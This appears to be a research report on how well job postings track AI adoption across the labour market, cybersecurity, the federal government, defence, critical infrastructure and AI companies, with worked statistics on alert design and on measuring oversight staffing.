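Dodini and Smith found a fall in postings by comparing occupations instead of firms. They used the tasks people give to Claude to measure how much of each occupation AI could automate, then tracked Lightcast postings in Texas before and after ChatGPT's release. They compared occupations within the same industry, so a hiring slump in one industry, such as technology, would not by itself produce the result. For every ten-percentage-point difference in the share of tasks AI could automate, postings in the more exposed occupation were 5% lower by the end of 2023 and about 8% lower by early 2025. National results were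 similar.

Among firms that posted jobs throughout the period, the more exposed ones had cut their postings by 8–9% by early 2026, so new firms that need fewer people did not explain the fall. Dodini and Smith estimate that AI reduced total online postings in Texas by 1.8% in 2024 and 2.6% in 2025.

Texas employers reported a smaller effect. In the Dallas Fed's May 2026 survey of 313 executives, 66% said their firms used AI, according to Hoodline's *Texas companies rush into AI, say hiring has barely budged* (2026). Of those firms, 10% said AI had reduced their need for workers and 76% said it had made no difference. So about 7% of all surveyed firms reported needing fewer workers because of AI. If those firms were of average size, they would have had to cut their postings by about 40% to lower the state total by 2.6%.

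A cut that large is possible, because postings vary much more than employment. Suppose a firm with 100 employees replaces 20 leavers a year. If AI lets it manage with 95, it advertises only 15 jobs in the first year, a 25% fall in postings for a 5% fall in staff. The next year it replaces 19 leavers, so its postings almost recover even though it uses as much AI as before. But the gap between the two sources could also mean that something other than AI caused part of the fall in postings, or that executives hadn't noticed AI's effect on their hiring.

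Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, also used Lightcast postings to compare more and less exposed occupations, and found no statistically significant fall in postings for the more exposed ones. Their estimates were negative and consistent with a modest decline, but they rule out anything close to mass displacement. A second measure of exposure produced the same result. Workers in their survey who used generative AI in their jobs put the chance of losing those jobs to it within two years at 25% on average, a much higher risk than postings or layoffs showed.

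### Junior jobs and AI agents

The effects may fall mainly on junior workers. Hosseini and Lichtinger used postings for "GenAI integrators" to identify firms adopting AI, then tracked junior and senior employment there using career records for about 65 million US workers. According to Gan's summary, junior employment at those firms fell by about 9% relative to other firms within six quarters of early 2023. The firms hired fewer juniors but did not dismiss more, and senior employment showed no break in its trend.

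This is the closest any of these studies comes to linking an AI posting with a later change inside the firm. It doesn't show that the posting came first, because the comparison starts in early 2023 for all firms, and some may have advertised for an integrator only after junior hiring had slowed. Firms that advertise for integrators may also differ from others in ways that affect junior hiring.

In a November 2026 study of AI agents, Borri and colleagues found a similar split between junior and senior jobs. They measured exposure using share prices, and a listed company one standard deviation more exposed than another had 2.11% slower growth in postings over the next six months and 3.20% slower over nine.

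Investors might mark down a company's shares because they already expect it to stop hiring, so the researchers also studied postings before and after the sudden release of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code 2.0 in September 2025. Before the release, a company's exposure had no clear relation to its growth in postings. In every month from October, more exposed companies had slower growth, and over six months the gap was 4.73% for each standard deviation of exposure. The gap was 4.54% for non-senior jobs, and the release had no clear effect on senior jobs. When the researchers compared postings within the same occupation, the gap was 3.28%, so differences in the mix of jobs explain only part of the gap.

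There was no earlier gap, so this is better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, but it still depends on nothing else having slowed hiring at the same companies that autumn. The timing is also evidence against the idea that agents had already taken over the work. On OpenRouter, agents accounted for only 10.3% of AI use in October 2025, when the gap appeared, and for 53.9% by the following April. Some companies may have slowed their hiring because they expected agents to do the work later.

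### Why a fall is hard to interpret

Interest rates rose sharply in the United States in 2022 and 2023, just as ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates make expansion more expensive, and some economists argue that the occupations most exposed to AI are concentrated in rate-sensitive industries. Gan tested this for employment between 2019 and 2025 and found that sensitivity to interest rates made no clear difference. This is some evidence against the interest-rate explanation, though employment changes more slowly than postings and might not show a temporary hiring freeze.

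Earlier over-hiring can produce the same pattern. If a software company posted 100 jobs in 2019, 180 in early 2022 and 100 in 2024, its postings fell by 44% from the peak but not at all from 2019. Studies that compare postings with the months before ChatGPT start close to that peak. Comparing occupations within an industry removes only the part of the hiring boom they shared, and programmers may have had a larger boom than accountants at the same company.

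Remote work is another complication. Gan cites a 2026 study by Lambert and Schindler that found occupations exposed to AI are largely ones people can do from home. When the study included both AI exposure and remote work in its hiring regressions, the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

The trend may also be older than generative AI. Employment was already growing more slowly in occupations with high AI exposure in 2016–19. According to Gan, this growth gap narrowed during the pandemic and then widened. In 2022–25 it was about 1.6 times as large as in 2016–19, though the difference between the two periods was not statistically significant. Data starting in 2019 would show a sharp downturn that, in data starting in 2016, might look like an earlier trend resuming.

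Postings can fall before a company uses AI, either because managers expect AI to do the work or for unrelated reasons. If they fall because AI is already doing the work, the fall comes during or after its use. A fall in postings for claims analysts could therefore mean that an insurer's AI already processes claims, that its directors hope it will next year, or that fewer people are buying insurance. The fall is evidence of AI use only in the first case.

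### Which postings could come first

Nobody has measured these lags directly, so the order below is a judgement based on what each kind of posting is for.

| Posting | Likely timing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists to build a firm's own AI system | Before use | The system needs people to build it |
| Staff to introduce AI tools the firm has bought | Shortly before or during use | Some firms hire first, while others buy the tools and then look for help |
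| Ordinary jobs that ask for AI skills | During or after use | Employers tend to ask for tools that their staff already have |
| Notices that AI screens applicants | After use begins | The employer already has the system |
| Slogans about AI | No fixed order | They may describe a plan, a product or nothing in particular |
| Fewer ordinary jobs | During or after use | AI must be doing the work, unless managers are acting on expectations |

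Specialist postings are therefore the most likely to appear before AI use, but only for AI that a firm builds itself. Babina and colleagues found a delay between hiring specialists and higher sales, which is consistent with this, though the systems may have been running well before sales rose. A firm's first AI posting is also more likely to precede use than its later ones, since a bank advertising for its fiftieth machine-learning engineer has probably used AI for years. A forecasting test could separate first postings from later ones by counting the firms in each sector that post an AI job for the first time.

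The timing could also change as AI becomes ordinary. Kalyani and colleagues warn that employers eventually stop mentioning a technology that everyone uses, as they have with electricity. If insurers assume that every claims analyst can use a chatbot, they will stop asking for the skill. The AI posting share would then fall while use kept rising, and *c* in the forecasting equation could turn negative.

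## How well postings track defence, cybersecurity, government and critical infrastructure

Armed forces, intelligence agencies and utilities publish little about how they use AI, so job postings are among the few public clues. Secrecy also makes those postings harder to interpret, and sometimes very few of them mention AI. Civilian agencies in the United States do publish lists of their AI uses, which an analyst can compare with their job postings.

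### Cybersecurity

In the CSET study *U.S. Demand for Talent at the Intersection of AI and Cybersecurity*, Martinez and Musser (2020) used Burning Glass postings to count jobs that called for both AI and cybersecurity skills. They defined an AI job as one that listed any skill in artificial intelligence, machine learning, data science or natural language processing. A security job listed any skill from seven groups, such as network security and firewall software. A manual check found many unrelated postings, so they dropped five career areas, including health care. They suspected that hospitals produced false matches because US privacy law often requires health workers to have training in information security.

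Postings that met both tests rose from a few hundred in 2010 to about 34,000 in 2019, though the reported growth of 2,700% implies a starting figure nearer 1,200. They were still uncommon in 2019, when about 10% of AI postings asked for security skills and about 5% of security postings asked for AI skills.

Most of these jobs seem to have been AI jobs with some security added. Martinez and Musser compared the mix of job titles in each group using cosine similarity, which is 0 for two groups with no titles in common and 1 for two with identical mixes:

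similarity = Σ(*A* × *B*) ÷ [√Σ*A*² × √Σ*B*²]

Here *A* and *B* are the numbers of postings with a given title in the two groups, and Σ sums over all titles. Jobs that needed both skills scored 0.89 against AI jobs and 0.67 against security jobs. A bank's data scientist who had to know about data protection could therefore count the same as an analyst who used AI to spot intruders. The count could also understate investment in AI for security, because a company can hire its AI and security staff separately.

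Recent figures are much higher. CyberSeek (2025), a joint project of Lightcast, the trade association CompTIA and a US government programme, examined 514,359 American security postings. Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026), produced with ten other companies, used Indeed postings from the G7 countries.

| Source | Security postings | How it identifies AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
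| Martinez and Musser | US, 2019 | List of skills | About 5% |
| CyberSeek | US, May 2024 to April 2025 | Stated AI skill requirement | About 10% |
| Cisco | G7, October 2024 to March 2025 | Keywords | 14.2% |
| Cisco | G7, October 2025 to March 2026 | Keywords | 28.5% |

Only the last two rows use the same method, so the doubling between them is the best evidence of a trend. Cisco describes these as postings that require AI skills, but the method follows the Indeed AI Tracker, so postings with slogans about "AI-powered" protection count too. Ontario's disclosure rule may have raised the share slightly from January 2026, but it can't account for most of the rise, because the series had already passed 25% in August 2025.

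Security postings that mention AI are hard to interpret because they may refer to a tool for defenders, a system that needs protection or a tool for attackers. Among security postings that mentioned AI agents, Cisco found that 42% asked for skills in securing AI models and 27% for experience of red-teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it. If a bank hires someone to red-team its customer chatbot, the posting is good evidence that the bank uses AI in customer service, but not that it uses AI to defend its network.

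In a 2026 survey by SANS, a security training organisation, 34% of the organisations that were adding roles had filled positions for AI security specialists. This suggests that postings for these jobs reflect real hiring, although the figure excludes organisations that weren't adding roles.

CSET now uses separate classifiers to identify AI development and cybersecurity jobs. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Updates to PATHWISE, our emerging technology talent tracking tool* describes a map of both kinds of job by US region, with data up to April 2026. The map should show more clearly where the specialists are, but its AI count leaves out security analysts who only supervise AI agents bought from outside suppliers.

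Of the sectors considered here, postings are most useful for cybersecurity and finance. Security employers name their tools and post many jobs, and several sources agree that AI has become a common part of the work. The postings are much weaker evidence of how many organisations defend themselves with AI. They may also give little warning, since Cisco calls posting data a lagging indicator of what AI can do.

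### Federal hiring and the government's own list of AI uses

The US government advertises civilian jobs on its own site, USAJOBS. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the think tank Brookings, covers more than 165,000 of these announcements from January 2016 to 10 March 2026, in seven job categories likely to include AI staff. Filtering out routine IT and non-technical jobs left about 56,000, of which just over 1,600 explicitly mentioned AI skills.

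These AI job announcements rose from 184 in 2021 to 318 in 2024, helped by a recruitment drive under President Biden. They then fell from about 26 a month in 2024 to 11 a month between January 2025 and March 2026, a total of 160 for that period. Over almost the same period, the number of AI uses that agencies reported rose by 69%, to 3,611. An analyst who looked only at the job announcements would have concluded that the government was cutting back on AI.

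The Trump administration's cuts to the federal workforce and a general decline in hiring explain the fall in announcements. But agencies could also expand their use of AI without recruiting. Contractors helped develop 72% of the deployed systems whose development agencies described. Brookings also found that some recent announcements for jobs meant to speed up AI adoption mentioned neither AI nor technology, so a keyword search would miss them.

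The inventories of AI uses also have faults, and the size of the increase depends on how one treats them. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports a 105% increase from 1,757 uses in 2024, whereas the Brookings figures imply a base of about 2,130. NASA alone went from 18 uses to 425. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, a spokeswoman attributed this to a change in reporting and said there had been no major change in actual use. Without NASA, the increase from the higher base is about 51%.

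The inventory also includes uses that are not in operation. According to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of the 3,611 uses, or about half. FedScoop reports that they had retired roughly 9%.

The most widespread uses may hardly affect the total. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), tells agencies to report off-the-shelf commercial AI in a consolidated form instead of listing every instance. An OMB official told a conference that more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had each given at least 10,000 employees a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Copilot. A laboratory's small pilot project could add more to the total than one of these chatbots.

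The inventories also vary in accuracy. In an earlier review, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, told 15 agencies to add missing information to their inventories and make the data follow guidance. Brookings found that some agencies had listed ordinary statistical software as AI. Even so, 26 agencies reported more uses in 2025 than in 2024, so the increase doesn't depend on NASA or any other single agency.

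Data from the consultancy PwC suggest the same division of labour between agencies and contractors. In PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer*, 94.6% of American AI postings in government were for people who use AI and 5.4% for people who develop it, the lowest developer share of any sector. PwC takes this as a sign of broad adoption across government work. The low developer share could also arise because agencies leave most of the development to contractors.

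Federal job announcements are therefore a reasonable record of the government's attempts to recruit its own AI specialists, but a poor measure of its AI use. The inventories are a much better measure of AI use at civilian agencies, provided that the analyst separates deployed systems from planned ones and checks whether large jumps come from changes in reporting.

### Defence contractors and jobs that require clearance

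The Defense Department and certain intelligence agencies don't have to report to the federal inventory, and other agencies can leave out national security uses. Most of the visible recruitment is by contractors. Between 2010 and 2019, CACI, a government contractor, had the most postings for people with both AI and security skills, with 3,736. Booz Allen Hamilton and Raytheon, which also do a lot of government work, were in the top 15. Martinez and Musser found no large change in such postings in public administration over the same decade, but pointed out that the government could be benefiting from the contractors' staff.

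An industry breakdown hides defence work, because it counts a consultancy's intelligence analyst under professional services and a missile maker's engineer under manufacturing, even if both work only for the Pentagon. *U.S. Demand for AI-Related Talent* (Toney and Flagg, 2020) found that between 27% and 33% of AI-related postings had no industry code in each year from 2010 to 2019.

Indeed Hiring Lab avoided the problem by using a list of companies, 25 of Europe's largest defence firms. By November 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the firms' postings had doubled from their 2021 average. In May 2025 they were still 41% above that average, while postings in the wider market had slipped just below their 2021 level. Software development was the largest category of the firms' UK postings, at 14.5%.

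These figures describe defence hiring in general. The 14.5% is not the share of postings that involve AI, because software for a radar or a payroll system may involve none. In its list of the largest firms, Indeed Hiring Lab isolated the defence units of a few groups, such as Airbus, but counted most companies in full, including Rolls-Royce, which also makes engines for airliners. The list also leaves out start-ups, which may produce much of the new military AI. Searching the same companies' postings for AI skills would be a sensible next step.

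Contracting can make AI postings rise and fall out of step with the use of AI. Suppose that two contractors bid to supply an army with software that finds vehicles in drone footage. Before the contract is awarded, each advertises 30 engineering jobs to show that it could staff the project. The data then contain 60 AI postings for one system. The winner stops advertising once it has its team, perhaps two years before any soldier uses the software. If a rival takes over the contract five years later and advertises the same 30 jobs, AI postings jump again, although the army is still using the same system.

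Security clearance also distorts what postings show. Employers usually have to state that a job requires clearance, since this rules out most applicants, but they may describe the work only as support for a customer's mission. Brookings lists clearance among the causes of slow federal hiring, so counts of open postings may give cleared jobs too much weight. Employers can also fill these jobs without advertising publicly, through referrals, recruitment sites restricted to people with clearance, or transfers from a contract that is ending. Armed forces can assign serving personnel to AI work, and Lightcast removes some military advertisements as spam. Most of these omissions make military AI look rarer than it is, while duplicate bids make it look more common, and the two effects may not cancel out.

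### Small numbers and quarterly changes

A narrow sector may have so few AI postings that chance alone can produce what looks like a trend. Suppose a sector has 400 postings in a quarter and 12 of them are AI postings, a share of 3%. If *p* is the share and *n* the number of postings, then:

standard error = √[*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*] = √(0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.85 percentage points

Two standard errors either side of 3% give a rough range of 1.3% to 4.7%. An exact calculation, which suits small counts better, gives a 95% range of about 1.6% to 5.2%. Even if the 400 postings are all the postings in the sector, the range shows how far the sector's underlying tendency to advertise AI jobs could be from 3%.

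If the next quarter has 18 AI postings out of 400, the share rises from 3% to 4.5%, a 50% increase. Even with no underlying change, a difference at least this large would occur about a quarter of the time. The sector would need about 1,200 postings in each quarter to clearly distinguish such a rise from chance.

The calculation assumes that postings are independent, which is a poor assumption in defence. If the 12 AI postings came in four batches of three, one per new contract, the range would widen to roughly 0.8% to 7.7%.

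Published figures often leave out the counts readers need to judge whether a change could be due to chance. Army Technology (2022) called Europe the fastest-growing region for AI hiring by military companies because its share of their AI postings had risen from 12.3% to 14.3% in a year. From these shares alone, a reader could be confident that the rise wasn't chance only if each of the two quarters compared had at least about 2,200 AI postings. The rise could also have come from a fall in American postings, since the figure is a share of the world total.

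Cisco is more open about a similar case. It found that postings for digital forensics analysts grew by 453%, the fastest growth of any security job, but it warns that the base was small and calls the result only an early sign. The fall in federal AI announcements is far too large to be chance, even though the monthly numbers are tiny. Combining four quarters and publishing the counts next to the percentages would prevent most false alarms.

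### Procurement records

Contracts show what a military is paying for, so they are the obvious check on defence postings. CSET has studied Chinese military requests for bids and contract award notices from 2023 and 2024.

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the Chinese military. Some are for systems to support commanders' decisions, detect ships and submarines, and create or identify deepfakes. Most requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments and prototypes. The researchers found no requests for major weapons systems. The documents are good evidence of what the military wants, but they only weakly indicate which systems it already has.

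McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) used 2,857 award notices in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*. They identified candidates with a long list of Chinese keywords, then sorted them both with further keywords and with a language model. A person decided where the two methods disagreed. Their broad definition included data collection and hardware that might support AI.

The notices list 1,560 winning organisations. Of the 338 that won at least two contracts, close to three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. The 2,090 notices that gave a price totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. There were 1,249 notices from May to December 2024, about a fifth more than the 1,039 in the same months of 2023. Job postings could have shown which of these companies were recruiting AI staff, but probably not which were supplying the military or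 for how much.

Award notices omit secret contracts, so McFaul and colleagues don't treat them as representative of Chinese military purchases. A rise in public notices could also mean that the military is publishing more of what it buys. The same doubt applies to comparisons of total spending, such as CSET's judgment, in its first study of these contracts, that the Chinese military was investing roughly as much in AI as the US military.

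| Record | What it can show | Position relative to deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Request for bids | What the buyer wants | Before any supplier has agreed to provide it |
| Posting for developers | Skills a contractor needs | Before a contract, or during development |
| Award notice | Buyer, supplier and often the price | After a commitment to pay, usually before delivery |
| Posting for operators or maintenance staff | Skills needed to run a system | Shortly before or during use |
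| Inventory of AI uses | The use and its stage | Any stage from planning to retirement |

A contract award notice is usually closer to deployment than a contractor's posting for AI engineers, because the buyer has chosen a supplier and committed money. The award is still some way from deployment, since a prototype may fail its tests. A posting for someone to maintain a named system at a military base can be closer than either. The strongest public evidence would be an award for a system followed by postings for people to install it, train its users and keep it running.

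### Whether employers hide what they are doing

CSET's researchers learned about Chinese military plans from documents the military published for its suppliers. Foreign governments can read Western job advertisements in the same way. Employers in sensitive fields know this, so they have a reason to reveal as little as they can.

Military and government bodies also need to attract companies and job applicants, which can give them a reason to be explicit. Probasco and colleagues call the Chinese military's requests strikingly explicit, and think this was probably to interest commercial companies that had not worked with the military before. Those requests are no longer accessible online. Brookings warns that a job announcement that doesn't mention AI may put off qualified applicants.

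An employer that has to balance recruiting against secrecy is more likely to conceal the purpose and place of the work than the skills it requires. A contractor can ask for experience in computer vision without saying what the system will look at. If most employers do this, censorship should affect lists of skills less than classifiers that rely on a description of the duties, as the one built by Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita partly does. An analyst could test this by comparing cleared and uncleared postings from the same contractor. If both list AI skills but only the uncleared ones explain the work, the contractor is probably censoring the duties.

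Changes in secrecy can distort trends more than a constant level of secrecy can. If contractors removed AI terms from their advertisements after a security scare, the share of postings that mention AI would fall even if the work stayed the same. Deleting old advertisements would matter less, because companies such as Lightcast copy many of them within a day or two of posting.

In defence, job postings can identify contractors that are building AI teams and some of the skills they want. Postings can't establish whether a military is using AI, and a lack of AI postings isn't evidence that it doesn't use AI. Procurement records deserve more weight where they are public.

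### Energy, water, health and finance

In PwC's analysis of Lightcast data, 2.8% of US postings required AI skills in 2025, and the share rose in all eight sectors it examined, including energy, health and finance. PwC's 2.8% is well above the 1.6% that Liu and Webber found, also in Lightcast data, probably because PwC counts basic AI literacy too.

For critical infrastructure, such sector figures are often too broad. PwC combines energy with utilities and resources, so a single percentage can cover both an electricity grid and an oil company. The percentage also doesn't distinguish AI jobs in the office from those in operations. A power company may advertise for a data scientist to predict customers' bills or to help balance supply and demand on the grid. Both are AI postings in the same sector, but only the grid job suggests that AI could affect the electricity supply.

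Energy postings that ask for AI skills offer 87% higher pay than those that don't, compared with a 24% premium in government. This suggests that the energy postings asking for AI skills are mostly for specialists, so they can help identify companies that are developing AI but are weak evidence about its use in operations.

Water is even harder to track through job postings because many suppliers are small local bodies that seldom advertise. An AI posting share for one region could therefore easily rest on fewer AI postings than the 12 in the example above. Official inventories don't fill the gap. EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) covers AI use by the agency, which regulates US drinking water, but not by the utilities it oversees. An analyst would learn more by asking the utilities directly than by counting their advertisements.

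Surveys are a better guide than postings to AI deployment in health care. The sector has plenty of postings to analyse, 20.3% of the US total, but many of the AI mentions that Stahle found in them concerned recruitment software, and the sector buys much of its AI ready-made.

Postings track finance better than any other part of critical infrastructure, because banks have long built their own systems to detect fraud. Five of the 15 employers with the most postings for combined AI and security skills in the 2010s were banks, insurers or other financial companies, and the sector's demand for people with these skills nearly quadrupled between 2016 and 2019. Finance also ranks near the top in surveys of firms and workers. The evidence is strongest for large institutions, since a small credit union is more likely to buy its fraud detection from a supplier.

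## What postings can add to the monitoring of AI risk

Job postings can help a financial regulator or a government AI safety institute decide where to send a limited number of inspectors and questionnaires. They are most useful for this decision because a wrong guess leads to little more than a wasted visit. These bodies also want to know which sectors are building AI into operations where a failure would do serious harm, and whether safeguards are keeping pace, but postings are much weaker evidence on both questions.

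### Who already uses hiring data

The clearest official endorsement of job postings as a monitoring source comes from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities. *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) lists postings among the public sources that authorities can use, and names Indeed, Lightcast and the LinkUp map as suppliers. The FSB recommends trends in AI-related roles as a "proxy indicator", to use alongside patents and technology spending or where direct data are hard to get.

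The FSB surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses, from 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most respondents collected some data on AI adoption, usually by surveying financial firms, and some analysed job postings. Fewer than half collected data every year, and none more often. Monthly data on postings could therefore draw attention to a change between surveys.

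The FSB also warns that public indicators seldom reveal what a firm uses AI for or how critical it is to the business. One of its main worries is that many institutions will come to depend on the same few AI suppliers. Job postings are poorly suited to detecting this dependence. Banks mostly buy access to existing generative AI models because building their own would cost too much. If ten banks automate customer service with the same supplier's model, they may not advertise any AI jobs.

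Central banks differ in whether they use job postings. Liu and Webber at the Federal Reserve and researchers at the Atlanta Fed use them, while Allen, in a Federal Reserve note about monitoring adoption, uses only surveys. The OECD counts AI jobs with Lightcast's skill lists, according to CSET. Job sites also give their figures directly to officials. In response to a US government request for information on AI, Indeed (2025) reported that the share of its postings mentioning generative AI had risen from 0.1% in January 2024 to 0.3% by early 2025.

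### Choosing where to inspect or survey

Suppose electricity companies' postings for AI specialists double in a year, and several of the new ones ask for experience with grid control. A regulator could reasonably call the companies, add questions about AI to the next routine inspection, or bring forward a survey of the sector. It could not conclude that AI is controlling the grid, because the companies may not have hired anyone yet, and the finished system may only give forecasts to a human operator. New rules or restrictions would need evidence from the companies themselves.

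Regulators have an advantage over statisticians because they can read the advertisements. A statistician calculates a national AI posting share from hundreds of thousands of postings, too many to read, but a supervisor of 200 banks might have only a few dozen relevant ones each month. One advertisement for an engineer to "automate credit refusals" is a better reason to visit a bank than a two-point rise in its AI posting share.

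Firms buy a lot of AI without hiring for it, so a lack of growth in AI postings is a poor reason to leave a sector unexamined. Inspectors who relied only on postings would keep visiting firms that build AI and never learn what the buyers were doing. A supervisor that can examine 20 of its 200 banks a year might choose 14 with the help of postings and draw the other six at random. If the random banks use AI in critical operations just as often as the other 14, the postings aren't helping. With only six random banks a year, the supervisor would need several years to be sure.

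### Why most alerts could be false

A regulator that watches many sectors will probably want an automatic alert. Suppose it follows 100 sectors, five of which have a real surge in AI use. The alert catches four of the five, but it also goes off in 10% of the other 95, or 9.5 sectors on average. It classifies almost 90% of sectors correctly, but 9.5 of the 13.5 alerts, or about 70%, are false because real surges are rare.

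Running the test every month makes a false alert more likely over time. With a 10% chance of a false alert each month, and if the errors were independent from month to month, a sector with no surge would have a 72% chance of at least one false alert within a year (1 − 0.9¹²).

One remedy for false alarms is to wait until a second source flags the same sector. Suppose that a survey, like the postings, catches 80% of real surges and wrongly flags 10% of other sectors, and that its errors are independent of those in the postings. If 5 of 100 sectors have a real surge, both sources would flag, on average, 5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 3.2 sectors with a surge and 95 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.95 without one.

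| Rule for raising an alert | Real surges caught, out of 5 | False alerts | Alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postings alone | 4.0 | 9.5 | 70% |
| Both sources, independent errors | 3.2 | 0.95 | 23% |
| Both sources, but the second repeats half of the first's false alerts | 3.2 | 4.75 | 60% |
| Either source, independent errors | 4.8 | 18.05 | 79% |

Requiring both sources to show a surge cuts false alerts by 90%, but the regulator misses 1.8 of the five real surges instead of one. This is worthwhile if an alert leads to an expensive inspection. If it leads only to a phone call, and a missed surge could be dangerous, the regulator might do better to act when either source shows a surge, even though four in five calls will be unnecessary.

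A second source adds little when it has the same errors as the first. Postings, earnings calls and surveys of executives, for example, can all exaggerate AI use when it is fashionable. Payment records and surveys that ask about specific uses are less prone to this, though either may cover the wrong firms.

Finance shows how such a check might work. In the Census Bureau's BTOS, AI use in the sector rose by 9.3 percentage points in the year to September 2025, from about 7% of firms to almost 17%. By then, growth had slowed in most of the other large industries Allen examined. A regulator who received an alert from financial job postings that summer would have had good reason to take it seriously. But the FSB cautions that the survey covers the largest financial institutions unevenly, and those are the institutions whose failure would do the most damage.

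Many false alerts will come from ordinary changes in how employers write postings. Adrjan of Indeed Hiring Lab, quoted in Facilities Dive, says that postings for truck drivers and physical therapists increasingly require familiarity with AI, though not necessarily deep technical skill. A transport regulator whose alert counted every mention of AI could therefore mistake a new line in drivers' advertisements for the arrival of self-driving trucks. A fall in total postings can also set off an alert based on AI's share of them. Requiring the number of specialist postings to rise as well would prevent many of these false alerts.

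### Whether safeguards keep pace

A regulator would want to know if a sector was hiring people to build AI much faster than people to test and supervise it. The closest published figure comes from Indeed Hiring Lab, which searched AI postings in 22 countries for terms such as "responsible AI", "AI ethics", "AI governance" and "AI safety". On average, 0.9% of AI postings contained such a term in 2025, compared with almost none in 2019. The share was 1% in the US and 1.7% in the Netherlands, the highest among the larger markets.

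These are shares of AI postings, which are a small part of all postings. At the end of 2025, AI postings made up 4.2% of all US postings. At that level, a 1% share would be about four postings in every 10,000, and a single sector could easily have fewer than a dozen such postings in a quarter.

Hiring Lab reasons that if the best level is above 1%, companies are investing too little in reducing AI's risks. But the 1% is the share of AI postings that use certain terms, which is not a measure of investment. An engineer's posting that promises "a culture of responsible AI" counts as much as one for the head of a safety team. In the United States, the highest shares were in law, at 3.5% of AI postings, and in banking and finance and research and development, both at 2.3%. Having lawyers use AI within professional rules is a different safeguard from having engineers test whether a model can be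 trusted, and postings for technology occupations, which build most AI systems, tended to mention AI without these terms.

The figures also seem to be of little use for judging regulation. Hiring Lab found no link between the strength of a country's AI laws and its share of responsible AI postings. It suggests that companies may use responsible AI terms to protect their reputation, and that multinationals reuse the same advertisement in several countries. A rise in these postings after a new law would therefore be weak evidence that the law was working.

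A fall in the share of AI postings that mention responsible AI can be just as misleading. If 10 of 1,000 AI postings mention it, and employers then add a notice about AI screening to 400 other postings that are then counted as AI postings, the share drops from 1% to 0.7% even though nobody has cut a safety job.

A better measure would compare two kinds of job, both identified by their duties. CSET's classifier already identifies people who develop AI, and a second classifier could identify those whose main work is to test, secure, audit or govern it. The ratio of overseers to developers in postings would still describe new hiring, not existing staff. Suppose a sector employs 1,000 AI developers and 100 people who oversee their systems, or 10 for every 100 developers. It then hires 200 developers and 10 overseers. The ratio in the postings is only 5 per 100, which looks as if oversight has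 halved, but the ratio among staff falls only from 10 to 9.2. High turnover can instead make oversight appear to grow, because a governance team that loses half its members every year will advertise constantly without getting any larger.

If postings for AI developers rose for a year while postings for oversight roles stayed flat, a regulator could reasonably ask firms who reviews their AI systems and how many systems each reviewer covers. It could not conclude that the systems were unsafe, because existing staff may be doing the reviews. Banks, for example, already employ people to check their financial models and may have them check AI systems as well. A rise in oversight hiring would not prove that systems were safe either, since a firm may be recruiting in response to an incident or may give the new team no power to stop a launch.

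### Reading the hiring of AI companies

The main question about hiring at the companies that develop the most advanced models is how far AI is taking over their research. If AI systems did most of the work of improving AI, progress could speed up while fewer people understood or controlled it.

CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop, lists employment patterns among the possible signs that AI research and development is being automated. For instance, a company that laid off junior research engineers while recruiting research scientists might expect to automate the engineers' work soon but not the scientists'. CSET does not mark this indicator as especially valuable or easy to collect, and warns that companies could sideline their researchers well before hiring or firing changed.

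In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures, including the number of researchers at each company. They would count researchers by team, so that outsiders could compare the size of safety teams with that of teams training new models, and would exclude sales staff and people who build products on top of existing models. They think third parties could start with public sources such as LinkedIn. Job postings could add the skills and seniority a company wants, though a company that recruits through personal contacts may advertise few of its most important research jobs.

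Fewer researchers might mean more automation, but Chan and colleagues point out that funding, the job market or a change of strategy could also explain a fall. They expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, so the number of researchers could even rise. A simple calculation shows why:

researchers needed = researchers now × growth in research × share of work still left to people

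Suppose a company has 100 researchers and AI takes over 80% of their work, leaving 20%. If the company then wants three times as much research, it needs 100 × 3 × 0.2 = 60 people. If cheaper research leads it to want six times as much, it needs 120. The same degree of automation could therefore lead the company to cut its research staff or to advertise for more. Its research staff is certain to shrink only when the share of work left to people approaches zero, and by then a warning would be of little use.

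Postings for particular specialists can suggest what a company plans to work on, but often not why. If an AI company advertised for ten virologists, it might be training a model to design vaccines, or testing whether its existing models could help someone make a weapon. A government would be justified in asking which, but not in announcing that the company was developing dangerous biological capabilities. It would also be justified in asking why a company had suddenly stopped hiring for a safety team, although the reason might be that the team was full.

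The companies' own disclosures already show changes that job postings would miss. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers how much its researchers use AI agents, how that use compares with the cost of human labour, and how the researchers divide their time. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results. In October, agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

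When an OpenAI researcher hands an afternoon's work to an agent, the researcher's job title stays the same and the company has no reason to post a job. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the number of OpenAI staff outside software development who use the company's coding agent, Codex, had grown 12-fold since August 2025. Some were doing technical tasks that their job descriptions didn't include, so even someone who read those descriptions perfectly would have missed the change.

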